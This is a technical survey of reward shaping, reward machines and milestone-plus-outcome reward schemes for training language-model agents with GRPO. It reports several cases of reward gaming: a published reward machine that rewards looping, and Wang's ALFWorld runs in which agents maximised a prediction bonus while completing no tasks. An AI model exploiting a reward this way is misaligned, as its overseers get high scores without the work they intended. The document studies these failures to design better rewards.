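Recent papers disagree about whether the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged covers a potential learned during training. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, say it does, so they can keep improving their potential without biasing the policy. Bahrpeyma argues that if the potential depends on the learner's own estimates or stored data, the shaped task is no longer a fixed problem over the environment's states, and that nobody should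 claim the original guarantee for it.

The added rewards cancel regardless of why the potential changed, as long as the potential added on arriving at a state equals the potential subtracted on leaving it. Their total for each rollout is then −Φ_0(s_0), so policies that start from the same state keep their ranking. Bahrpeyma's point matters for learning, because a learner that estimates future reward from the environment's state alone will get different rewards for the same move as the potential changes, and there is no theorem on how well it will learn.

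The matching can fail in practice because many algorithms store old steps and learn from them again. Suppose the state "order retrieved" had a potential of 0.5 when the agent arrived and 0.8 when it left. Without discounting, every rollout through that state loses 0.3 compared with rollouts that avoid it. Bahrpeyma notes that recomputing both terms with the current potential avoids the mismatch, because the 1999 theorem then applies to each version of the potential. Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored rewards after each update, so their claim holds, though for this stored data it depends on the 1999 theorem rather than the 2012 extension they cite.

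Forbes and colleagues describe a separate dispute over a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential-based one. A 2022 paper showed that the conversion can change the best policy. But the method's potentials depended on the action as well as on time, so the result doesn't show that potentials depending only on state and time can change the best policy.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, show how easily the guarantee is lost. In their system, a language model splits a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current subgoal g. The potential Φ is proportional to this score, and the added reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). They claim that this reward preserves the best policy for any bounded potential, however wrong the scores are.

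When the agent completes a subgoal, the reward's arrival term uses the old subgoal's potential, but the departure term in the next step uses the new subgoal's potential. If the potential is 1 for the finished subgoal and 0 for the next, the agent gains a full point that is never subtracted. This point acts as a milestone bonus, so the two-route example applies. Using the new subgoal in the arrival term would fix the problem.

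The proposition also omits the condition that the potential be zero at terminal states. Hounwanou and colleagues check the proposition on a task with three states, where moving forward twice gives a reward of 1 and any other action gives −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of 0.9. With the potential set to 1 everywhere, they get a shaped value of 0.71. If the terminal potential had been zero, the shaped value would have been −0.10, so their terminal potential can't have been zero.

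All four potentials tested left the best policy unchanged, but some others would change it. If the terminal state has a potential of −2 and every other state has a potential of 0, finishing the task is worth −0.72 and going back and forth forever is worth about −0.47, so the best policy is never to finish.

### Why exact shaping cancels in GRPO

The rollouts in a GRPO group all start from the same state, s_0. With potential-based shaping, no discounting and a potential of zero at the end, the total reward of rollout i becomes

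R_i′ = R_i − Φ(s_0)

The group's mean falls by Φ(s_0) as well, and its standard deviation doesn't change. The advantage is therefore

A_i′ = (R_i − Φ(s_0) − mean(R) + Φ(s_0)) / std(R) = A_i

The shaping has no effect at all. If every exchange in a group fails, every advantage is still zero, however far each attempt got.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, even without groups, every rollout that misses the goal has the same return if the only reward is for reaching the goal and the terminal potential is zero. To speed up learning, the paper drops the zero terminal potential, and so loses the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged.

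Trainers who use GRPO face the same choice. When every rollout in a group fails, a milestone reward can give GRPO a learning signal only if some failed rollouts keep more credit than others, which the theorem does not allow.

Some methods give each turn its own return, the sum of the rewards from that turn onward. Shaping then lowers the return from turn t by Φ(s_t), the potential of the state before the agent acts. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* prove that, in tasks of fixed length, shaping likewise lowers the value of every policy from state s, and of every action there, by Φ(s). The difference between an action's value and the average action's value therefore stays the same.

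A subtracted number that doesn't depend on the action is a baseline. It leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but can reduce the noise. If an exchange fails after the agent has reached a potential of 0.75, the final turn gets −0.75 and the first turn, which started from 0, gets 0. The mistake at the end is therefore penalized more than the correct lookup at the start. But the lookup still gets no positive credit, and if the trainer then normalizes returns across turns from different states, the average direction is no longer guaranteed to be exactly unchanged.

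Discounting can also cause trouble. If the designer uses a γ below 1 in the shaping formula but adds the rewards up without discounting, the total contains an extra term:

−(1 − γ) Σ Φ(s_t), for t from 1 to T − 1

With γ = 0.99, an agent that spends 50 turns at a potential of 0.75 loses 0.375 in reward. An agent that makes progress early and then proceeds slowly loses more than one that makes no progress.

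### Where the speed-up comes from

Shaping can speed up other algorithms because they update their estimates before the rollout ends. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of future reward, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. It updates each Q-value using the reward just received and its estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. A rise in potential therefore changes the Q-value immediately, long before later shaping rewards cancel the gain.

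In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect on such learners as changing their initial Q-values. A learner that starts with Q-values equal to Φ(s) and receives no shaping makes the same updates as one that starts at zero and receives shaping. Bahrpeyma explains that the two also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. The equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that it fails for potentials that change over time.

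Shaping therefore works partly by steering exploration. Once an action has raised the potential, it looks better than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it. Whether this happens depends on the agent's starting estimates of the actions' values, as Müller and Kudenko showed in a 25-by-25 grid. They used the ideal potential, the true value of each state, so every best action earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less.

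When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. If Q-values start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks good even if it's poor. Starting at 0 led to fast learning but unsteady results, and starting at 0.01 made them steady.

Starting values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every nonterminal state, which adds b to the reward for every step except the last. The shaping rewards still telescope, but the reward for the last step changes by b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, lowering the reward for each earlier step by 0.01 lowers the reward for the last step by 1, which cancels an outcome reward of 1. A learner may then avoid ending the task during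 early exploration. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable when rollouts are short or when it matters which terminal state the agent reaches.

Discounting also means that an action must raise the potential by a minimum amount to earn a positive added reward. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.75, an increase smaller than about 0.0076 earns a negative added reward. A potential that rises in clear steps, such as a count of milestones, avoids this problem more easily than one that rises gradually.

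Third, shaping speeds up learning by letting the learner assign credit over a short horizon. If a learner looks only k steps ahead, the shaping contributes γ^k Φ(s_{t+k}) − Φ(s_t), which is roughly the progress made in those steps. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 analysis by Laud and DeJong that explains shaping as reducing the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. But the later shaping rewards that cancel this contribution fall beyond the horizon, so the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the learner correctly estimates what comes later.

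GRPO with whole-rollout rewards has no learned value estimates and no short horizon, so it gets none of these benefits.

### Learning the potential from a vision model

Müller and Kudenko's 2026 paper tests learned potentials on simulated robot arms. A vision-language model compares two pictures of the scene with a description of the goal and chooses the picture that shows more progress. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its output, scaled to between 0 and 0.9, becomes the potential. The potential stays below the goal reward of 1 so that reaching the goal still earns a positive reward after the potential drops to zero.

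The vision models were small and often wrong. Their accuracy on seven tasks ranged from 47.7% to 75.3%, while always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. On a button-pressing task, the model chose the second picture about 81% of the time, even though Müller and Kudenko showed it every pair in both orders.

Shaping still improved on the outcome reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly in the two where the choices were no better than chance. In the button task, where the choices were 59.4% accurate, shaping also beat a detailed reward that people wrote using information hidden from the agent. Adding the learned score directly as a reward, without the potential formula, interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks. These results are averages over five training runs.

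To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision model with correct answers and flipped a fixed share of them. In 20 runs per setting on a door-opening task, clear gains began at 60% accuracy. With every answer wrong, the agent learned slowly at first but still learned the task, which is consistent with the theorem. It also ended up ahead of the agent with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko think this may be because any potential makes the agent explore more. That may also explain some of the benefit at higher accuracies.

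These experiments used Soft Actor-Critic, which bootstraps from learned value estimates and so can benefit from exact shaping in a way that GRPO can't. Hounwanou and colleagues measured how well a language model plans, and its subgoals covered 54.8% of those that people had written for 20 tasks. They left learning speed to later work, so they offer no comparable evidence for progress scores from a language model.

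Exact shaping can also slow learning. Forbes and colleagues tested several ways to keep an exploration bonus from changing the best policy in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards. One method subtracts all the accumulated bonuses at the end of the episode, and another gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training. None of the existing methods did better than the ordinary bonus, which isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

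Their own method changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions the task's reward favours, and it outperformed the ordinary bonus. It uses learned estimates of future task reward and future bonus to decide when to make the change, so using it with GRPO would require adding back the kind of value model that GRPO was designed to avoid.

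## How can ordered milestones be written as a reward machine?

A language-model agent can reach too many states for a designer to write down a potential for each one. A reward machine reduces them to a few stages. It is a finite-state machine, a set of stages connected by arrows, and each arrow has an event that triggers the move and a reward for making it. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea for tasks where the reward depends on what the agent has already done. In its main example, an agent moving around a grid that represents an office building gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office with coffee, provided it hasn't stepped on any decorations, and nothing for arriving without coffee.

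### States, events and transitions

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine as

⟨U, u_0, F, δ_u, δ_r⟩

Here U is a finite set of machine states, u_0 is the starting state and F is the set of terminal states. At each step, the machine receives σ, the set of events that have just occurred. The function δ_u(u, σ) gives the next machine state, and δ_r(u, σ) gives the reward. In the general version, δ_r returns a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on quantities such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

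A labelling function L(s, a, s′) produces the events by checking the environment before and after each action. In the shop, this function would be the program that checks the log of tool calls.

A learner that sees only the agent's location can't predict the reward for reaching the office, because the same move sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. If the learner also sees the machine's state, the reward depends only on the current pair (s, u), the action and the result, so the problem is memoryless, or Markov. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that every policy earns the same expected return in this enlarged problem as in the original one. Standard learning algorithms therefore apply, along with their convergence guarantees.

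A language-model agent usually has a record of its earlier actions in its context, so it has less need for the machine state as a memory, but the program that calculates the reward still needs that state.

### The shop exchange as a machine

The exchange needs four working stages and two endings. The machine begins at *start*. Identifying the customer moves it to *customer known*, and opening the right order moves it to *order open*. The customer lookup is optional, so a second arrow runs directly from *start* to *order open* for customers who give their order number. A search that returns a suitable cheaper chair moves the machine to *replacement found*, and submitting the correct exchange moves it to *done*, with a reward of 1. From any stage, a wrong change to the database moves it to *failed*, with a reward of 0. Anything else leaves the machine where it is.

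A missing arrow in a reward machine can do more harm than a missing bonus, because the agent may complete the task and earn nothing. Suppose a customer supplies the exact item number of the cheaper chair, and the agent submits a correct exchange without searching. The machine has no arrow from *order open* to *done*, so it gives no reward for the exchange. Designers can avoid this by calculating the outcome reward separately and using the machine only for progress rewards.

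### Potentials by value iteration

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, developed a way to calculate a potential from the machine alone, which the 2020 paper also describes. It treats the machine as a small game in which the agent can trigger any event at will, and finds the value of each stage by repeating this update until nothing changes:

v(u) = max over σ of [δ_r(u, σ) + γ v(δ_u(u, σ))]

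All values start at 0, and γ is 0.9. On the first pass, *replacement found* rises to 1, because the next event can earn the reward. On the second pass, *order open* rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, *customer known* and *start* both rise to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The route from *start* through the customer lookup is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so *start* gets its value from the direct arrow to *order open*. A fourth pass changes nothing, and both endings stay at 0.

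*Start* and *customer known* have the same value, so the optional lookup doesn't count as progress. That is reasonable when the customer has given an order number. Without one, the agent needs the lookup but still gets no credit for it, because the calculation assumes that the agent can always skip the lookup.

There are two ways to turn these values into a potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues use Φ = −v. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use positive values and calculate them with a discount factor of 0.9, while the agent learns with 0.99. The machine's discount should be lower, they explain, because a single machine transition can take the agent many steps. The added reward in both cases is γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), which for the exchange gives:

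| What happens | Added reward, Φ = −v, γ = 0.9 | Added reward, Φ = v, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress at *start* | 0.081 | −0.0081 |
| Customer identified | 0.081 | −0.0081 |
| Right order opened | 0 | 0.081 |
| No progress at *order open* | 0.09 | −0.009 |
| Replacement found | 0 | 0.09 |
| No progress at *replacement found* | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Correct exchange | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong exchange from *replacement found* | 1 | −1 |

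With negative potentials, the agent earns nothing at the moment it makes progress, but each later step earns slightly more than before. A wrong exchange earns 1, a side effect that Toro Icarte and colleagues point out. This happens because good and bad endings must have the same potential. A correct exchange is still better, since it earns 2 once the outcome reward is included. Failing is also no better than waiting forever, because 0.1 per step, discounted at 0.9, adds up to 1 as well.

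Positive potentials give rewards that look more like milestone rewards. The agent gains some reward for opening the order and finding the chair, loses a little for each idle step, and loses 1 for a wrong exchange. For a correct exchange, it loses the same 1 but gains the outcome reward, for a net of 0. Parac and Ardon also discount the final reward, which lowers every value by a tenth and leaves a net gain of 0.1 for finishing.

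Shaping from the machine improved ordinary Q-learning in Toro Icarte and colleagues' grid worlds, but it made every method worse when one network had to learn ten tasks of touching moving balls in a given order. Exact shaping cancels out in GRPO with whole-rollout rewards, so a trainer would have to put ordinary rewards on the machine's arrows instead and lose the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

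### What a machine can express that a list of bonuses can't

A list of bonuses gives the same credit for an event whenever it happens. A reward machine can make the credit depend on the sequence of events, so that finding a chair counts only once the agent knows which chair the customer bought. If the event is momentary, an agent that searches for chairs before opening the customer's order would have to repeat the search to get credit. Defining the event as a lasting fact, such as "the log contains a suitable chair", avoids the repeated search.

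A reward machine can also let the agent reach milestones in different orders. In a Minecraft-like grid world, an earlier task format required the agent to collect iron and wood in a fixed order before making a bridge. Toro Icarte and colleagues rewrote the task as a machine with a branch for each order, so the agent can collect either material first.

A reward machine makes it easy to avoid rewarding the same step twice. Once the right order is open, opening it again triggers no arrow, so the agent gets no reward for repeating the step. Designers can still draw a loop when the task requires repetition, such as when a simulated robot has to run back and forth between two places.

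The structure also lets a learner reuse experience. After each action, it can calculate the reward and next stage for every machine state, not just the current one, and learn from them all. If an agent reaches the office without coffee, the trip earns nothing, but the learner can record that the same trip would have earned a reward of 1 with coffee. In the running task, this method averaged 9 laps per attempt by the end of training. The same learning algorithm without it did no better than random, even after 30 million steps.

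A third method trained a separate policy for each arrow and completed about 6 laps, because each policy was rewarded for reaching the next point as fast as possible and overshot it. In the office, the same approach sends the agent to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would make the whole trip shorter.

Reusing experience this way would be awkward for a language-model agent. The reuse requires an algorithm that can learn from actions the current policy didn't take, and GRPO mainly uses fresh rollouts. The agent's context is also a problem, because a transcript in which nobody has opened the order makes little sense when paired with the stage *order open*.

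### Machines written by language models

Drawing a machine by hand takes expertise. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one language model proposes the stages, arrows and rewards, and another criticizes them over several rounds. The models also write a short instruction for each stage and a Python function to detect each event. The agent receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so what it learns about picking up a blue key can help it pick up a red one.

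They used GPT-4o for most tasks and tested the reward machines in grid worlds, a Minecraft-like game and simulated robot arms. On three hard puzzles with keys and doors, only the agent with a reward machine learned anything. In the Minecraft-like game, the agent with a reward machine learned to gather wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while the same algorithm rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. These results are averages over three training runs.

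People had to correct several of the reward machines. One left out what happens if the agent drops a key, another gave too few intermediate rewards, and the machines for the robot arms led the agent to grasp an object without moving it to its destination. Nobody corrected the 1,000 machines for another set of grid-world tasks, but only an LLM judge assessed them.

Some published machines still have faults. The robot-arm machine from Creus Castanyer and colleagues rewards going in circles, although they say none of their machines does. Approaching the object adds 0.20, grasping it adds 0.40, and dropping it subtracts 0.40 and returns the machine to the start, so each loop gains 0.20. The game's machine, as printed, attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to arrows that don't exist.

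They also argue that the best policy stays the same if no loop has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent could earn without finishing. This argument fails when success is uncertain. In the earlier two-route example, a milestone bonus of 0.5 meets both conditions but still makes the less reliable route worth more.

Parac and Ardon measured errors in the machines more directly by giving the model Gemma-4-31B twelve tasks, such as "place the cube into the drawer and open the window", and comparing its machines with ones experts had written. When the model chose its own events and built each machine from smaller parts, 114 of 120 machines were equivalent to the experts' versions. The other six were malformed, for example because the same event led to two different stages. When experts supplied the events, all 120 machines were correct if the model built them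 from parts, but only 87 were correct if it wrote each machine in one piece.

The same model then detected events in images from a grid world, a robot simulation and a 3D room. Parac and Ardon trained agents on the experts' machines, not the generated ones. These agents succeeded in 53% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, and beat all three methods without machines on every task. On the cube-and-window task, they succeeded in 73% of attempts, compared with 2% for the best alternative. The comparison therefore supports giving an agent a correct machine, but it doesn't show how much the six malformed machines would have reduced performance.

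### How much of this has reached language-model agents?

All of these experiments trained small networks or tables of values to control movement in grids, games and simulated robots. Language models wrote the reward machines or recognized events, but none learned from the rewards. No published experiment seems to train a tool-using language model on rewards from an explicit reward machine.

Finite-state machines already guide AI agents during long tasks. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a finite-state machine moves an engineering agent between generating, checking and refining its work. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a language model turns a user's brief into steps with prerequisites, each marked as to do, blocked, done or cancelled. The system can show the agent this list or refuse actions that violate it. Because the system already tracks each step's status, a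 designer could attach rewards to changes in it.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), the closest training experiment, trained a language-model agent on rewards from a finite-state machine that the agent couldn't see. Over 300 rounds and three training runs, the reward never trended upward. The result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence because the training algorithm was basic, the agent wasn't allowed to reason in writing, and hiding the machine removes the main advantage of having one. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) trains customer-service agents on rewards for individual turns, which it designs by analysing rollouts.

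### Noisy events, unknown subgoals and too many states

If a reward machine treats every event label as correct, one wrong label can put it in the wrong state. Parac and Ardon flipped 2% of event labels at random in a grid-world task that required visiting six objects in a partly fixed order. The machine ended up in the wrong state in 46% of attempts, and the success rate fell from 98% to 55%.

They reduce the damage by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. Suppose the detector reports something red under the agent but neither a circle nor a triangle. Every object in that world has a shape, so the report is probably wrong, and in their worked example the probability that the agent hasn't reached a red object is still 94%. With 2% of labels flipped, this method raised success to 79%. But it needs an estimate of the detector's error rates. When 5% of labels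 were wrong and the estimate was 10%, the agent never succeeded.

The shop's log records which order the agent opened, so that event can be detected reliably. Checking whether the customer agreed to the price difference may need an LLM judge, which reintroduces the same problem.

For some tasks, nobody can list the subgoals beforehand. A researcher looking for the cause of an unexplained result, for example, may not know which steps were useful until the end. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) describes a system that learns both the events and the reward machine from experience. On navigation tasks, its agents generally beat agents with an ordinary learned memory. The researchers still had to tell the system how many kinds of event existed. The machine also learns by predicting the agent's rewards, so it learns nothing if every attempt earns 0.

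The number of states can also grow quickly. A fixed sequence of n subgoals needs n + 1 states, but n subgoals in any order need 2^n, one for each combination already completed. A task of exchanging ten items in any order would need 1,024. Constraints on order reduce the number. Visiting six objects in any order takes 64 states, while visiting two red ones, then two blue, then two green takes 10, not counting the failure state. A finite machine can't count without limit, so a task like "process every order in the queue" needs a maximum length or a separate counter. If the subgoals don't depend on one another, the number completed can serve as the potential, without a reward machine.

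## How are progress rewards combined with the final outcome?

Exact shaping cancels out in GRPO, so trainers who want to learn from failed rollouts have to let the agent keep some of its progress reward. They then need to stop that reward from outweighing the outcome. The simplest approach adds the two, with a small weight w on progress:

R_i = R_i^O + w R_i^M

Here R_i^O is the outcome reward of rollout i and R_i^M is its milestone reward. The sum goes into the usual GRPO formula. Other methods normalize the two rewards separately, compare rollouts turn by turn, or compare only the rollouts that reached the same milestone.

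### Why a small weight doesn't keep a milestone small

Suppose four exchanges all fail, but in one of them the agent retrieves the right order. With w = 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is about 0.043, so the first rollout has an advantage of 0.075 / 0.043, or about 1.73. The others have −0.58. If the first exchange had succeeded and earned a reward of 1, the advantages would be exactly the same. (Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both cases.)

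The weight affects the advantages when the outcome varies within a group. Suppose one exchange succeeds, one retrieves the order but fails, and two achieve nothing. The rewards are 1.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.73, −0.43, −0.65 and −0.65. Reaching the milestone only reduces the penalty for failing. Early in training on a hard task, though, most groups contain no success, so the progress reward largely determines what the agent learns, however small its weight.

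That may be what the trainer wants, since progress is the only signal when no attempt succeeds. But it does harm if the agent can raise its progress reward without getting closer to the goal. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested such a reward, mainly in the household text game ALFWorld. At each step the agent predicted features of what it would see next and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt, while completing the task earned 10.

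All eleven runs that combined the prediction reward with GRPO's usual normalization collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly but using all 50 steps and completing no tasks. Success rates were 1% or less with reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success was 51.6% with the prediction reward and 52.6% without it, so the reward no longer caused collapse but didn't improve success.

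The software made the problem worse by normalizing over individual steps instead of whole rollouts. An advantage can't exceed about 1.73 in a group of four values, but it can reach about 14 in a pool of 200 steps, and Wang measured values between 5 and 9. Milestones are usually harder to exploit than a prediction score, so they won't necessarily cause collapse. But a random reward with the same variance still cut success to 23.4%, even though no policy could exploit it.

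More generally, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division amplifies noise when a group's rewards barely differ. *EIBench* (2026) addresses this by setting a minimum for the standard deviation. With a minimum of 0.2, the advantage of 1.73 in the example falls to 0.375. Trainers can also subtract the mean without dividing, which gives 0.075.

Dropping the division also has drawbacks. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the variance of a question's rewards indicates how sharply the policy gradient changes for that question, so the division acts as an adaptive step size. On math problems, the division helped most in the middle of training.

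### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward within the group before adding them:

A_i = A_i^O + w A_i^M

A_i^O is the GRPO advantage calculated from the outcome rewards alone, and A_i^M is the advantage from the milestone rewards alone. A final step normalizes the sums across the whole training batch so that adding more kinds of reward doesn't enlarge the update.

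According to the GDPO paper, adding rewards together before normalizing them hides differences between rollouts. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, and one rollout earns neither. GRPO gives the other rollout an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

The more important change for milestones is that the weight now comes after the normalization, so it still has an effect when every rollout fails. The table shows the advantage of a failed exchange that retrieved the right order, with w = 0.1. In the first column, all four exchanges fail and only this one reaches the milestone. In the second, another exchange also reaches the milestone and succeeds.

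| Method | All four fail | One of the others succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalize | 1.73 | −0.43 |
| Add, then normalize with a minimum deviation of 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.43 |
| Add, then subtract the mean only | 0.075 | −0.20 |
| Normalize separately, then add (before the batch step) | 0.17 | −0.48 |

This protection is lost if every rollout in the batch fails, because w then multiplies every advantage and the batch step divides it out.

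Liu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call tools, rewarding correct calls and correct formatting. Replacing GRPO with GDPO raised average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8% for the smaller model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for the larger. When they kept GRPO but removed the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format.

These results are weak evidence about long tasks, because the rewards applied to single responses and no trained model reached 5% on the test's multi-turn problems. In Wang's experiments with agents, separate normalization prevented the collapse, but the two runs that used it finished at 27.9% and 32.1%, below matching runs with no added reward.

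In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result. None of the four search agent variants that normalized each reward separately did better than an earlier version that normalized a single combined reward. Verma's explanation is that the rewards for correct answers, use of evidence and search cost tended to move together, so normalizing them separately produced conflicting updates. This is weak evidence, because the budget was small, one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory.

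Milestone and outcome rewards are bound to be correlated, since a successful exchange normally reaches every milestone. *CorrGRPO* (2026) corrects for correlations between rewards, but when combined with GDPO it only multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, which can't resolve a conflict between the rewards.

Verma got better results from a gate, which makes the rewards for good behaviour depend on a correct answer. Liu and colleagues similarly gated a reward for short solutions to mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gate raised accuracy on a hard competition test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong solutions rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Reducing the weight on length to a half, without a gate, had barely changed how often solutions were too long.

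Gating a reward, so that it counts only when the exchange succeeds, suits a secondary goal such as brevity. It defeats the purpose of a milestone reward, because failed exchanges then get zero reward, just as they would with an outcome reward alone.

### Comparing the same turn across rollouts

All these formulas give every action in a rollout the same advantage. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, avoid this with MT-GRPO, or multi-turn GRPO. It normalizes the intermediate rewards separately at each turn. In a rollout of K turns, turn k receives

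A_{i,k} = Σ α^{l−k} A^M_{i,l} + α^{K−k} A^O_i, for l from k to K − 1

A^M_{i,l} is the normalized intermediate reward for turn l, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. A turn gets credit for its own reward and any later rewards, but not for earlier ones, so the final write gets no credit for the earlier lookup.

MT-GRPO was tested on a two-turn task in which a 7-billion-parameter model searched Wikipedia and then answered a question. The model answered 50.1% of questions correctly when trained with MT-GRPO, compared with 33.5% when the rewards were merged into one score per rollout. The agent trained on the outcome alone scored zero on both its answers and its search calls, so the merged version is the more informative comparison.

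Actions can be compared fairly only if they start from the same state, so MT-GRPO samples a new group at every turn before the last. This takes G^{K−1} rollouts, where G is the group size and K is the number of turns. With groups of eight and five turns, that is 8^4, or 4,096. All the rollouts must also have the same number of turns. Wei and colleagues consider this many rollouts impractical on long tasks, and their other experiments use PPO, an older algorithm that estimates future reward with a second trained model. With PPO, rewarding each turn raised average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 43.2% to 44.7%.

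The fixed length can hurt performance. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran MT-GRPO with one search per question and scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. MT-GRPO averaged 50.6, slightly above plain GRPO's 49.2, but on one set of questions that require combining several facts, it scored 46.5 while GRPO scored 53.0.

A version that needs no extra rollouts compares turns at the same position in ordinary rollouts, but the third turn may be a database lookup in one rollout and a question to the customer in another. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) instead pools all the turns in a group. Each turn receives λ times its progress reward, and the last turn also receives (1 − λ) times the final reward. The method normalizes all these rewards together before passing credit back to earlier turns.

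Subtracting an average can also turn a reward into a penalty. If a useful search earns 0.1 but the group's average is 0.3, its advantage is negative. *LOTAPO* (2026) drops a turn's progress signal when this happens. *EIBench* subtracts each rollout's own average progress reward, so progress only moves credit between the turns of that rollout. This leaves the outcome signal intact, but when every rollout fails, the one that got furthest receives no more total credit than the others. The choice of method may not matter much, since *ExpRL* (2026) compared three ways of centring step rewards for reasoning problems and found broadly similar results.

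### Comparing rollouts that reached the same milestone

Wang and colleagues' method, BEACON, divides rollouts at milestones instead of turn numbers. A program written for each environment detects the milestones. In ALFWorld, these are changes such as picking up or heating an object, and in the simulated store WebShop, they are moves to pages nearer the right product. ScienceWorld, the text game about experiments, reports its own subgoals.

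A rollout that reaches K milestones has K completed segments and one unfinished segment. If the agent reaches milestone k at step t_k, each action in the segment leading up to it earns

r_t = R_ms γ^{t_k − t}

R_ms is the reward for a milestone and γ is 0.95. The action that completes the milestone earns the full amount, the one before it earns 95% of that, and so on. Actions in the unfinished segment earn nothing.

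BEACON then calculates two advantages. The trajectory-level advantage, A_i^traj, is GRPO's usual one and depends only on the outcome. The segment-level advantage compares an action's reward with a baseline for that segment:

A_{i,t}^seg = r_t − mean over rollouts j that reached milestone k of (R_k^(j) / n_k^(j))

R_k^(j) is the total reward that rollout j earned in segment k, and n_k^(j) is the number of actions it took there. The final advantage is the sum

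A_{i,t} = A_i^traj + λ A_{i,t}^seg

with λ = 1 in the experiments.

Suppose R_ms is 1, and two agents open the right order, one on its third action and the other on its fifth. Their average rewards per action are 0.951 and 0.905, so the baseline is their mean, 0.928. The action that opens the order gets a segment advantage of +0.07 for both agents, and the slower agent's first action gets −0.11. BEACON doesn't divide this advantage by a standard deviation, so a small milestone reward stays small even when every exchange fails.

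Entering a wrong item number later doesn't change these segment advantages, but it does lower the trajectory-level advantage. A correct lookup in a failed rollout therefore gets positive credit overall only if R_ms is large enough. In an example from Wang and colleagues, GRPO gives every action in a failed rollout an advantage of −2.50, while BEACON gives the milestone actions +0.51.

The method assumes that milestones are approximately Markov, meaning that once the agent reaches one, what happens next depends on the milestone state and not on how the agent got there. This is reasonable for picking up an object, but less so in the shop if one agent has used most of its turns finding the order or never asked about the customer's price limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that limits on time or resources weaken the assumption.

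The formula also leaves out any rollout that missed the milestone. BEACON compares actions only among rollouts that reached it, so missing it brings no segment-level penalty. The segment advantage mostly favours actions close to a milestone over earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and compared BEACON with GRPO and with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from identical states. The table shows success rates.

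| Test | GRPO, 1.5B | GiGPO, 1.5B | BEACON, 1.5B | GRPO, 7B | GiGPO, 7B | BEACON, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% | 77.6% | 90.8% | 94.5% |
| ALFWorld, long tasks | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% | 64.7% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 72.8% | 79.7% |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 64.3% |

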